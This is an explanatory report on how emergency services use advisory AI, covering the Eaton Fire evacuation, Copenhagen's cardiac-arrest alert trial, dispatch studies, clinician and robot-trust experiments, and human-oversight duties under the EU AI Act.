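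It is less clear whether the images would have changed the decision. At 9:52 the western fire was still in the mountains, and houses were burning in the east. As with the river readings in Valencia, someone would still have had to turn the map into a recommendation. Citygate recommends giving one specialist the sole job of following the fire and advising the commanders. In Los Angeles County's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026), the fire department says it has since adopted FireGuard and is testing another satellite service. FireRescue1's *CAL FIRE turns to AI mapping to sharpen wildfire planning* (2026) reports that CAL FIRE has also begun using AI to map buildings and evacuation routes. These maps could supply some of what the models lack, though they don't predict how fire will spread between houses.

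### The cost of checking first

Dispatchers can check a smoke alert in minutes and turn back an engine sent by mistake. An evacuation is much harder to reverse. Families may already be driving through smoke, and moving frail people is slow and risky. Rescuers needed several hours to empty one retirement community two blocks west of Lake Avenue. A mistaken plan of attack can also do harm, because crews sent to one ridge can't defend another, and they can't restore vegetation they have burned to stop the fire.

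Demanding more proof before an evacuation takes time, and the delay can do more harm than a false alarm. The auditor found that the fire department once took over 40 minutes to confirm the fire's location, and that the order for the threatened Altadena zones went out more than an hour after the department first learned of the possible danger.

Suppose that evacuating an area causes 1 unit of harm and prevents 50 if the fire arrives, and that the fire has a 10% chance of arriving. Evacuating at once prevents 5 units on average and causes 1, for a net benefit of 4. If the commanders wait for confirmation, they avoid all the false alarms, but the evacuation might then prevent only 25 units. The average net benefit of waiting would be 10% of 24, or 2.4, so they should evacuate at once. If waiting lost only a tenth of the protection, its net benefit would be 4.4, and they should wait. Waiting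 for confirmation is usually better after a smoke alert, but evacuating at once is better when a fast fire is burning above a sleeping town.

Commanders can also issue an evacuation warning, which is less disruptive than an order. It tells people to get ready and lets those who need more time leave early. In January 2025 the county sometimes warned the zones next to an evacuated one, but it had no policy of doing so. If it had followed such a policy at 9:00 p.m., when the orders reached Lake Avenue, people just across the street would have been warned more than six hours before their order. A simple program could have recommended this from the zone map alone, without predicting the fire.

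Precautions before a fire are often even easier to reverse. The Los Angeles city fire department left 28 available engines unstaffed on 7 January despite forecasts of extreme fire weather, and the Palisades Fire broke out that morning across the city from Altadena. According to the auditor, the department's review attributed the decision to perceived financial constraints, though Canyon News reports that current fire officials dispute this. The county fire department, with the same forecast, kept its off-going shift on duty. If the winds had been weaker, it would have sent those firefighters home after paying for a day of overtime.

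## Copenhagen's trial of AI alerts for emergency call-takers

Emergency calls are frequent enough to test advisory AI in a randomised experiment, unlike one-off disasters such as the Eaton Fire. In 2018 and 2019, researchers in Copenhagen tested an AI model that alerted call-takers when a patient seemed to be in cardiac arrest. They showed the alert on about half of the flagged calls, chosen at random, and hid it on the rest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model recognised more arrests than the call-takers did, but that showing them its alerts did not significantly improve their recognition.

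A person whose heart has stopped beating can't call for help, so the call-taker must recognise a cardiac arrest from a bystander's description, then send help and talk the bystander through chest compressions. According to *To explain or not to explain?*, which uses the Copenhagen system as its main example, survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without compressions. Cardiac arrests account for less than 1% of calls to the city's emergency line, and call-takers identified about 75% of them without AI.

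### From speech to an alert

According to Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, a neural network transcribed the call, and a classifier used the text to predict whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. The classifier updated its estimate every second, using everything both speakers had said so far. When the probability passed a preset threshold, an alert appeared prominently on the call-taker's main screen.

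Suppose a caller says her husband has collapsed, won't wake up and is snoring. Bystanders sometimes mistake the gasps of cardiac arrest for snoring. Each phrase might raise the estimate a little, until the last one takes it over the threshold.

The alert did not include a reason, and the system could not question the caller. The call-takers, who were nurses and paramedics, were free to ignore the alert. If they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once. The system could only recommend, so it belongs in the second of the four grades of authority.

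Before the trial, the model had been tested on recordings of past calls. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Puticiu, Pop and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study of 108,607 calls in which the model recognised 84.1% of cardiac arrests, compared with 72.5% for the call-takers, and took a median of 44 seconds instead of 54. Because the study used recordings, it couldn't show how call-takers would respond to an alert.

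### How the trial worked

The emergency service received 226,130 calls between 1 September 2018 and 31 December 2019. The model processed 169,049 of them and missed the rest because its servers were too small and kept going down.

The AI system flagged 5,847 calls as suspected cardiac arrests, and 5,242 of those were eligible for the trial. A random number generator assigned 2,581 to the alert group, where the call-taker saw the alert, and 2,661 to the control group, where the system recorded when the alert would have appeared but didn't show it. Because the researchers randomised calls rather than staff, the same call-taker could see an alert on one call and have it hidden on the next.

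The researchers then checked each call against the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry. They removed 4,283 calls because the registry did not confirm an arrest, and another 305 for reasons such as a repeated call about the same patient or a bystander who had already begun compressions. That left 654 arrests. The researchers had set the rules in advance, and an alert on a screen could hardly change whether the patient's heart had already stopped, so removing seven-eighths of the calls after randomisation is less worrying here than it would often be.

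| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Call-taker recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time until the model's alert | 83 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Average time until the call-taker recognised the arrest | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Call-taker began compression instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. For recognition, the main outcome, Blomberg and colleagues report a p-value of 0.15. If the alerts had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time.

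The calls the model processed, including those outside the trial, included 1,110 cardiac arrests. The model flagged 85.0% of them and the call-takers recognised 77.5%. But the model raised a false alarm on 2.6% of the calls without an arrest, compared with 0.4% for the call-takers. Because arrests are rare, only 17.8% of its alerts were correct. When call-takers suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time.

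The call-takers' 77.5% is much lower than the control group's 90.5% because the trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, which were evidently easier for people to recognise too.

### From accuracy to better decisions

A model can beat people on average and still help them very little. What it adds depends on two things:

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of arrests that people miss and the model flags} \times \text{share of those alerts that people accept}.$$

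Call-takers in the control group missed 9.5% of the cardiac arrests the model had flagged, so accepting every alert would have raised recognition by 9.5 percentage points. Recognition was only 2.6 points higher in the group that received alerts, which suggests that those call-takers accepted about 27% of the alerts that could have corrected them.

The first term in the formula depends on whether people and the model fail on different calls. Hildt reports that they missed the same patients, though the model missed fewer. If so, the model could have raised the share of arrests recognized from 77.5% to 85% at most, a gain of 7.5 points. A worse model that caught only half of all arrests could add about 11 points if it also caught half of the 22.5% that call-takers miss. An agency choosing a model therefore needs to know how it performs on the calls its own staff get wrong.

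Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if call-takers had accepted every alert, they would have recognised another 54 arrests across the two groups but sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulance runs for each additional arrest recognised. The extra runs are fewer than the 4,283 false alerts because call-takers had already sent a full cardiac arrest response to nearly two-thirds of those calls.

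Under the cost-loss rule, accepting every alert was worthwhile if the benefit of recognising an arrest outweighed the burden of 28 unnecessary ambulance runs. Many patients die even when the call-taker recognises the arrest. If one extra recognition in ten saved a life, each life saved would take about 280 unnecessary runs, which still seems worthwhile for a service that sent more than 56,000 ambulances over the period. The calculation is less favourable if physician-staffed vehicles are scarce, since each false alarm would tie up one of them too.

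The researchers set out to test whether the alerts would help call-takers recognise more cardiac arrests, and the result was inconclusive at best. Puticiu and colleagues write that the trial "further validated" real-time support, but it confirmed only that the model was about as accurate on live calls as on recordings.

### Why the alerts changed so little

The published data can be used to check whether the trial was too small and, to some extent, whether the alerts came too late. They can't show whether call-takers disbelieved the alerts, or whether false alarms or the lack of an explanation put them off.

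The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers planned for 712 arrests, enough to detect a difference of 10 points, and ended up with 654. But call-takers already recognised 90.5% of the flagged arrests, so a 10-point improvement was impossible. The counts in the table give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better. That range is consistent with call-takers accepting half of the useful alerts, but not all of them.

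If the 2.6-point difference was real, the alerts helped call-takers recognise about eight more of the 318 cardiac arrests, a worthwhile gain. A trial would need about 1,700 arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, which would take roughly seven years at this trial's pace.

A small sample is less likely to explain the time results. Call-takers who saw the alert recognised the cardiac arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared. When the alert was hidden, they recognised the arrest 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the alerts' true effect between 14 seconds faster and 16 seconds slower. Accepting each alert at once would have saved about 20 seconds, so call-takers evidently waited until they had heard enough to decide for themselves.

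The alert usually came early enough to make a difference, so late alerts can't explain the average result. Call-takers may still have been quicker than the model on many calls. But in the alert group they missed 22 arrests altogether, so they weren't quicker on those calls. By the time the alert came, they may have settled on another explanation, such as a faint or a seizure. The researchers recorded the time of each alert, so they could check whether early alerts worked better than late ones, but the published averages aren't enough to tell.

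Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the call-takers did not comply with the alerts. The log recorded whether a call-taker heeded an alert but not why, so one who thought the model was wrong would look the same as one who was too busy calming a frightened caller to read the screen. Comparing responses to false alerts would partly test whether call-takers believed what they saw. If they did, they should have sent full responses more often when a false alert was visible than when it was hidden. But the paper gives only the combined figure for both groups.

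Call-takers may have disbelieved the alerts because about 82% of them were false. The students in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues could check a doubtful alarm against the gauge, but a call-taker can only ask the caller another question. The number of alerts is a less likely problem, because 2,581 visible alerts over 16 months come to about five a day for the whole centre. So few of these were for real cardiac arrests that a call-taker would have had little chance to see the model be right. Every call-taker worked with the same alert threshold, so the trial can't show whether fewer false alarms would have made them more willing to act.

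The alerts came without an explanation. In *To explain or not to explain?*, Hildt suggests that this could have contributed to the call-takers' hesitancy, but she acknowledges that no empirical study has investigated why they didn't follow the alerts. Showing the caller's words that triggered the alert might have let a call-taker check it in a second or two, or it might have been one more thing to read. The trial compared an unexplained alert with no alert, so it doesn't show whether an explanation, or information without a recommendation, would have worked better.

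The design may also have hidden some of the benefit. A call-taker who saw an alert after a caller mentioned snoring might listen for snoring on later calls, including those in the control group. Blomberg and colleagues name this as a possible weakness and say they should have given the call-takers more training. Randomising whole call centres would avoid this carry-over between calls but would require many centres.

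### Later systems

The trial's model predates today's large language models, so its accuracy is a poor guide to what a 2026 system could do. Speech recognition has improved since then, and Hildt notes that the Danish model had trouble with dialects, accents and callers who did not speak Danish. Even so, false alarms are hard to avoid when cardiac arrests are so rare. For half its alerts to be right, a model with the same sensitivity could raise false alarms on no more than about 0.6% of calls without an arrest.

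There is much less new evidence on how call-takers respond. Corti, the Danish company behind the technology, also tried it in France and Italy in 2018 with the European Emergency Number Association (EENA). EENA's *Detecting out-of-hospital cardiac arrest using artificial intelligence* describes problems with data privacy and with getting the necessary recordings. A 2026 systematic review, also called *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, includes only three studies on recognising arrests and activating the emergency response.

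Seattle has used Corti's software during live calls since December 2023, but for a different decision. Beekman (2026) reports in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that the program processes all of the fire department's medical calls and prompts dispatchers to transfer some patients to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance right away. Dispatchers have the final say, and the department does not penalise them for ignoring a prompt.

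Dispatchers in Seattle do seem to have changed how they handle calls. In a 2024 press release, Corti credited the prompts and its technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line, a figure the fire department later corrected to 32%. Without a control group, it is hard to know how much of the increase the prompts caused. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, had also hoped that dispatchers would become more consistent with one another, but he said last year that they hadn't.

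A rise in referrals shows that dispatchers are following the AI's prompts, but it doesn't show that they are making better decisions. The department has no public figures on whether the AI improves outcomes for callers. When council members asked about the nurse line, the fire department said that tracking those calls was up to its ambulance contractor, FireRescue1 reports. Nobody can tell whether dispatchers are right to follow the prompts without knowing what happened to the patients.

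A false prompt in Seattle could delay an ambulance for someone who needs one, whereas a false alert in Copenhagen could send one unnecessarily. In 2022, before the AI prompts began, a woman whom Seattle dispatchers had referred to the nurse line waited more than ten hours for an ambulance and was later found dead at home. Her estate is suing. Sayre has said the next step is to use the AI for more serious calls, but the evidence from the nurse line is a weak basis for that because it doesn't show how often the prompts were wrong.

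### Where advice could help a dispatcher

Before building anything, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) observed the two-person team in Wales that decides when to send critical care specialists by helicopter or fast car (*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*). About 2,000 emergency calls come in each day, and the team sends specialists to about 15 incidents. Ordinary ambulance crews handle the rest. One researcher spent more than 50 hours getting to know the work, then recorded the team's interactions over 22 hours of shifts.

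The team makes three decisions on the way to sending specialists.

| Decision | What the dispatchers have to go on | How many calls get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to open a call | One line on a list: a code, a location, an age and a few words | All of them |
| Whether to investigate further | The call-taker's notes | More than half |
| Whether to send a team | The live call, or a conversation with someone at the scene | Less than 2% |

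Wilson and colleagues conclude that AI advice would fit best at the first decision. On a busy day the list can hold 250 calls, and fewer than 50 fit on the screen. The dispatchers also speak to each other or someone else about once every two minutes. When both are busy with specialists in the field, nobody may look at the list for half an hour. A program could check every call in that time and mark those most worth opening.

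In Copenhagen, the call-taker was already talking to the caller and had heard the same words that the model analysed. In Wales, the advice would concern calls that the dispatchers had not yet looked at, so it could draw their attention to something they would otherwise miss. A mistake would also do less harm, because opening the wrong call wastes a few seconds, while sending a helicopter to the wrong patient could leave another without one.

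The dispatchers were reluctant to let a program recommend sending a team. They wanted to see its reasoning, the evidence behind it and the steps they would have taken themselves. At a minimum, they wanted to know who had supplied the information, because "he isn't breathing" means more from a paramedic than from a panicking neighbour. One dispatcher said a colleague could explain a judgement in a few words and answer a challenge just as quickly. The staff expected a program's explanations to be long and its answers hard to get.

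Seeing the steps would also let them notice what the program had left out. On a call about a choking child, a clinician who hears a baby crying will ask whether that baby is the patient, since a crying baby is getting air. A transcript might omit the crying. The dispatchers also keep details in their heads, such as which crew has faulty equipment and which hospital is short of beds. Without the steps, they would have to redo most of the work to find out whether a recommendation accounted for any of this.

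Their caution is not simply algorithm aversion, because the ambulance service has also removed flags made by humans. It once let its call-takers flag calls for the specialist team, but the flags included many false alarms and missed many suitable cases, so they gave the team more work for no apparent benefit.

Wilson and colleagues did not test an AI tool, so the dispatchers who objected to long-winded explanations were partly objecting to a tool they had only imagined. A model also has the least information at the first decision. For example, when a heavy object has fallen on someone, the call-taker may code the call as a fall from a low height and leave out the crushing injury. A program that reads only the list would repeat that mistake.

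The researchers plan to display a simple score beside each call on the existing list. A score suits this work better than an alert with a fixed threshold because dispatchers can open nearly every call on a quiet night and only the highest-scoring ones on a busy night. They could also review a few calls each shift where their judgment differed from the score, which would quickly show them where the score was wrong. Only a trial could show whether the scores led dispatchers to send specialists to more of the patients who needed them.

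## Experiments on how advice is presented and whether people follow it

The Copenhagen trial left open whether a different kind of advice would have worked better. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested two kinds on clinicians trained to treat severe injuries. One display summarised the patient's condition, and the other added a recommendation to that summary. The clinicians made better decisions with the recommendation than with no AI, while the summary alone made no significant difference.

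### Twelve injured children

The 35 clinicians came from six American hospital systems. Twenty worked in surgery, ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care. Each watched 12 short videos based on real cases at a children's hospital in Washington. In each video, a narrator took about 90 seconds to give the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. The clinicians had until 30 seconds after the narrator stopped to decide which treatments the child needed. The researchers analysed two of those decisions, on blood transfusion and neurosurgery. They excluded one clinician who had trouble viewing the videos, which left 816 decisions by 34 people.

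The cases were hard ones, in which a statistical model had rated each child as borderline for one of the two treatments. For transfusions, two physicians had reviewed the child's records and agreed on the right answer. For neurosurgery, the right answer was whatever the hospital had done, which is a weaker standard because surgeons make mistakes.

The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its errors. The summary listed abnormal findings and showed whether vital signs were getting worse, and it filled in as the voice spoke. The recommendations appeared only after the voice finished. Each clinician was due to receive 12 recommendations, nine right and three wrong. The clinicians knew that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

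| | No AI | Summary only | Summary and recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per clinician | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Decisions analysed | 204 | 204 | 408 |
| Correct, if settled before the voice finished | 56% | 55% | 64% |
| Correct, if settled afterwards | 55% | 65% | 68% |
| Odds of a correct decision, relative to no AI (95% interval) | 1 | 1.26 (0.79–1.98) | 1.80 (1.21–2.70) |

The odds of a right decision (the ratio of right decisions to wrong ones) were 1.8 times as high with the recommendation as with no AI. The interval for the summary includes 1, so the summary may have had no effect. But the direct comparison between the two displays was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that adding a recommendation to a summary helps.

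Neither display measurably changed how long the clinicians took. They decided early in all three conditions and gave about half of their first answers before hearing any examination findings. They later changed only 11% of their first answers. In 134 of the 408 decisions where a recommendation was due, the clinician answered and moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared.

This early deciding makes the main result harder to interpret. The two AI displays were the same until the voice finished, yet the answers clinicians had settled on by then were right 64% of the time in one condition and 55% in the other. Some of that gap arises because clinicians who corrected an early mistake after seeing the recommendation were counted as settling later, but this happened only 16 times. Chance may explain much of the rest, or clinicians may have listened differently when they expected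 a recommendation. Either way, the recommendations probably had less effect than the main result suggests.

### When the recommendation was wrong

Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions. They decided correctly in 36, incorrectly in 34, and ran out of time in one. They switched to a wrong answer only twice after the bad advice appeared.

Bad advice can also do harm by confirming a mistake. In 27 of those decisions, the clinician had already chosen the wrong answer when the wrong recommendation appeared, and clinicians corrected only one of these mistakes. When the recommendation was right, they corrected 15 of 66 early mistakes, or about 23%. That is close to the rough estimate of 27% for Copenhagen's call-takers, though only the clinicians had seen a summary of the evidence.

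Clinicians made the right decision 65% of the time after a correct recommendation and 51% of the time after a wrong one. Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant effect of whether the recommendation was right, and the wrong recommendations all concerned borderline questions, which clinicians found harder anyway. The researchers had set the recommendations to be right 75% of the time, so a clinician who followed every one would have done better than the group did, but this doesn't show that clinicians should always follow a real system.

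Eighteen clinicians said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency physician valued even wrong advice because it "forces me to stop and think". A senior surgeon found it "discomfiting" when the system's advice differed from their own judgment, and a surgeon in training expected to be more afraid to go against the AI in a real emergency. The same display could therefore lead some members of a team to think harder and others to defer to the AI.

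Late advice may reach people after they have already decided, but people who get advice early may rely on it too much. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) summarises an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people disagreed with wrong AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds to decide and 67% of the time when they had 25. The participants were not experts and their task was predicting students' performance, but the result suggests that people in a hurry stay close to the first number they see.

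Mastrianni and colleagues propose that a system could also show what information is missing, how long it would take to get and how likely it is to change the recommendation. A dam crew might see "Open gate 3 by 9 p.m. unless the upper gauge reads below two metres at 8 p.m." The crew could then start clearing the river bank without committing to the release.

### Officers rate a program's plan

Simões-Marques, Teodoro and Nunes (2022), in *Decision-Making in Disaster Relief Operations*, tried a similar idea on a task closer to emergency command. They asked 12 navy officers, 11 of whom had disaster relief experience, to assign ten response units to 20 incidents after an imaginary natural disaster. Only travel time mattered in the easiest of the four scenarios. The other three added the units' skills, then each incident's priority, then the units' availability.

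The officers made their own plan for each scenario. Then they saw a plan from THEMIS, a disaster-management program, with an explanation in maps, tables and text. They rated the THEMIS plan from 1 to 6, and could reject it if they gave a reason and an alternative.

With advice, the officers' most common rating for ease was 6 in all four scenarios. Without it, they found each scenario harder than the last, and the most common rating fell from 4 to 1. Most of their own plans in the first scenario took far more total response time than the program's, and in the hardest scenario only a few came close to the program's score. That comparison favours the program, because the score measured exactly what the program was designed to minimise. An officer who kept a unit in reserve for a second landslide would have scored badly.

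The officers did not redo the assignment after seeing the program's plan, so the study measures whether they approved of the plan, not whether it changed their decisions. It shows that experienced officers like getting a good plan when the problem is complicated, but they never saw a bad plan, so it did not test whether they would notice one. One of the researchers sat with each officer as facilitator, which may have made it awkward to criticise the program.

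The experiment also can't show what effect the explanation had, because every officer received one. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that when the crowd was going a different way, people in a simulated evacuation were more likely to follow a robot if it explained itself. In some of the earlier studies that Mastrianni and colleagues review, explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice, and in others they made people more likely to accept it.

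An explanation that makes people more likely to follow advice is useful only when the advice is right. To help them reject bad advice, it has to include something they can check. If the screen shows "upper gauge at 3.2 metres and rising", a crew can send someone to look at the gauge, but they have no similar way to check "high confidence".

### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) describes the best-known case of too much compliance. In the main experiment, a robot led each of 26 people to a conference room. It performed badly on the way for half of them. Smoke and a fire alarm then simulated an emergency, and all 26 followed the robot's directions.

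Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment in which a hidden researcher controlled a robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. When the robot performed badly, it led people into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before entering the conference room. When people opened the conference room door, they saw smoke in the hallway and the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through.

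In follow-up tests, the robot's failures were more obvious. In some tests, it stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. In some, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit during the emergency. Most people who saw it point to the dark room did not leave the way they had come in, and some obeyed the robot even though furniture blocked the room.

The main result is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it sounds, because nothing showed the participants that the back exit was unsafe. People in real fires sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit because they prefer the door they know, so a robot that can change that habit might save lives. It is worrying, though, that the robot's earlier mistakes did not affect whether participants followed it. The dark room result is better evidence of bad judgement, but it comes from smaller exploratory tests.

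Most of the volunteers were college students in a university study, and they may have guessed that nobody would let them come to harm. The researchers suggest that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. According to Georgia Tech, people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Simulations can also present a different choice. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people navigated a virtual maze twice and chose each time whether to use the robot at all, a choice that someone facing a smoky hallway has no calm moment to consider.

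The result seems to contradict the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, in which false alarms made students slower to respond. Those students saw dozens of alarms and could check each one against a gauge. The people in the smoke had seen the robot do one unrelated task and had little else to guide them except the exit signs. A duty officer in an emergency office is somewhere in between, having seen the system on many quiet nights but never in a major flood.

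The researchers, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, conclude that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". No system works perfectly, but a flood program can at least withdraw its recommendation when a gauge stops reporting, instead of leaving it on the screen. A warning may not be enough, though, since some people who were told the robot had broken down followed it anyway.

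### An AI that beat human operators by 38.93%

*Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) reports that its AI was right 88% of the time, while human operators with disaster experience were right 63.34% of the time. The difference is about 25 percentage points, which the paper reports in relative terms as 38.93% higher accuracy. If that result applied to emergency command, it would be a strong reason to follow the AI's advice.

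The task was to label pictures and tweets. In each scenario, the AI or the person judged whether a tweet and its picture were informative about a disaster, what kind of humanitarian need they showed, and how bad the damage was. In the last two steps, they judged the damage in a satellite image and a drone image. The AI's test environment drew a random record at each step, so the five steps did not describe one disaster. If the AI asked for more data, it got a different record, not a closer look at the same place.

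The 61 participants were 30 volunteers, 19 disaster victims and 12 "stakeholders" involved in rescue or relief operations. The researchers recruited them mainly through social media and personal contacts. The stakeholders, who were closest to being emergency managers, scored 65%.

The AI had two advantages over the people. Trained classifiers gave it a confidence score for each possible label, which the people didn't get. The classifiers had also learned the datasets' labelling rules from thousands of examples, while the people had a short practice session. Some of those rules were hard to guess. For satellite images, the researchers counted minor damage as major damage, but for drone images they counted minor building damage as no damage.

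Most of the AI's lead over people came from the classifiers. Choosing the label with the highest score was right 82% of the time, so the structured decision-making accounts for only about a quarter of the gap. Some of the published figures also conflict. Dcruz and colleagues give the AI's average score as 1.4, but they report that it got the maximum score of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios, which would put the average above 4.5.

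The result supports using AI to sort pictures after a disaster, and newer models would probably do that better than those tested. But labelling pictures has little in common with commanding a response. Nobody in the study had to choose between two towns, send a crew into danger or decide whether to wake 50,000 people. The study also compared an AI working alone with people working alone. To learn whether the classifiers would be useful as advisers, researchers would have to show the classifiers' scores to half of the people and see whether that half did better.

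### What a system should do after an override

The experiments with the clinicians, the navy officers and the robot ended soon after people had accepted or rejected the advice. A flood can go on for days after a crew refuses to open a gate, and the reason for the refusal may stop being true within an hour. A reasonable system would log the refusal, raise the matter again if the facts change and, in serious cases, notify a supervisor.

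The log should include the crew's reason for refusing, but giving a reason takes extra work. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists disliked having to justify certain decisions to a support system because it added steps. To limit the extra work, a crew could tap one of a few common reasons, such as "gauge faulty" or "people on the river bank", and add details later.

The crew's reason for refusing a recommendation is useful during the flood as well as afterwards. If the crew reports a jammed gauge, the program should stop using that gauge, or its next recommendation will repeat the error. If the crew refused because campers were still on the river bank, the program should raise the matter again once somebody reports that the campers have left, even if the forecast is unchanged.

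Repeating a recommendation without new information is much harder to justify, because a crew that gives in at the fifth reminder has learned nothing since the first. Frequent alarms, especially false ones, can also cause alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or stop responding. This happens in hospitals, where bedside monitors sound all day for harmless reasons.

If a forecast updates every ten minutes for 12 hours, a program that repeats its advice after every update will interrupt the crew 72 times about one gate. If the program interrupts only when the chance of overtopping has doubled since the last interruption, a rise from 5% to 80% causes four interruptions. The screen can show the current chance throughout, so that the crew doesn't mistake silence for safety. The program should also report when the danger has passed and it no longer recommends opening the gate.

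Fewer interruptions won't be enough if most of them are wrong. Copenhagen's call-takers saw few alerts, but most were false, and the Welsh ambulance service dropped its call-takers' flags for a similar reason. An office therefore needs to track how often the repeated warnings are justified, as well as how many there are.

Aviation and medicine have rules for what to do when a colleague ignores a warning. Under the two-challenge rule, a pilot who questions a dangerous action twice without an adequate answer can take over the controls. In hospital versions, staff raise a concern twice and then take it to someone more senior. An advisory-only system can follow only the hospital version, because taking over the controls would give it authority it isn't supposed to have.

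These rules were a response to junior staff who kept quiet in front of their superiors. Software has the opposite problem, because it repeats itself as often as its settings allow. Even if the rules work well for people, that doesn't show that software should challenge people more. A copilot can also listen to the captain's answer and drop the objection. The Welsh dispatchers doubted that a program could discuss a decision that quickly.

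Whether involving a supervisor helps depends on the supervisor's judgement. In the earlier example, a crew rejected 20 of 100 recommendations, of which 8 were wrong and 12 were right, and the total loss from its errors was 16 units. Suppose every rejection goes to a supervisor. If the supervisor reverses 9 of the 12 mistaken rejections and 2 of the 8 sound ones, the loss falls to 11 units. If the supervisor knows less than the crew and reverses half of each, the loss rises to 18.

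The crew should therefore decide when the disagreement is small. If closing a barrier is worthwhile above a 2% chance of flooding, an office might involve a supervisor only above 20%, when a mistaken refusal would do serious harm. The office would need to name the supervisor and a deputy in advance, and the message to them should include both the crew's reason for refusing and the program's reason for recommending closure. If neither answers, the barrier stays open. Referring the decision to a supervisor would not have helped in Valencia, because the official with authority over the alert was already in the meeting where a technician proposed it.

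Reporting refusals to a supervisor could also discourage justified refusals. Some clinicians in the trauma experiment already worried that colleagues would distrust them if they went against the AI. An officer who knows that each refusal may lead to a call to a supervisor, possibly at night, might accept a doubtful recommendation to avoid the call. An office could test for this by including a few faulty recommendations in exercises and comparing how often officers reject them when refusals are reported to a supervisor and when they are not.

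## Who answers in law when advice is followed or overruled

The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to reject the systems' advice. Each country's liability law and a new EU directive on defective products, rather than the Act, determine who pays when rejecting or accepting that advice turns out badly. The Act leaves out many flood systems, and its duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027.

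### What the Act requires of the people in charge

The Act gives some duties to the provider, which develops a system, and others to the deployer, which uses it. If Copenhagen's call-taking AI came under these rules, the company Corti would be the provider and the ambulance service the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, notice faults, and disregard, override or reverse what it recommends. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state". The design must help them stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations.

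Awareness is a modest requirement. In the trauma experiment, the clinicians knew that the system could be wrong, but when bad advice agreed with their own early mistakes, they corrected only one in 27. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so it does not require a second person to confirm an evacuation order.

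Stopping an advisory program moves no machinery, but a duty officer could take the blank screen to mean there is no flood danger. When a system controls equipment, the safe state to leave that equipment in depends on conditions at the time. If somebody had stopped Rotterdam's barrier while it was closed and the sea was falling, the river behind it could have destroyed it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of a deployer, such as an emergency service that uses an AI system. The service must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, the service must suspend its use and tell the provider and the regulator.

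The Act requires human overseers to have authority over the AI, which may not include authority to act on its advice. Valencia's technicians could draft an alert but not send it. If an AI had written the draft, giving a technician the power to reject it might have satisfied the Act, but the alert would still have had to wait for the director.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, mainly so that providers and deployers can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act specifies that logs must identify the people who checked a result only for remote biometric identification systems. An ambulance service could therefore have a lawful log that shows an alert at 2:02 p.m. but not who rejected it or why.

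### Which emergency systems are high-risk

The Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. They include classifying emergency calls, prioritizing them and dispatching emergency services, as well as serving as a safety component in certain infrastructure, such as the water supply.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that keeping a person in charge doesn't take a system off the high-risk list, because human involvement cannot change what the system is for. A provider can claim an exemption if the system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Giving general background information may qualify as preparatory, but making a specific recommendation about the case does not. Of the four grades of authority, a system that only informs may therefore be exempt, while one that recommends is very unlikely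 to be.

The Commission has published examples on two web pages, the European Commission's *Essential Services* and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*.

| What the AI does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Listens to an emergency call and helps the call-taker recognise a life-threatening case | High-risk |
| Transcribes a call and picks out keywords | Outside the list |
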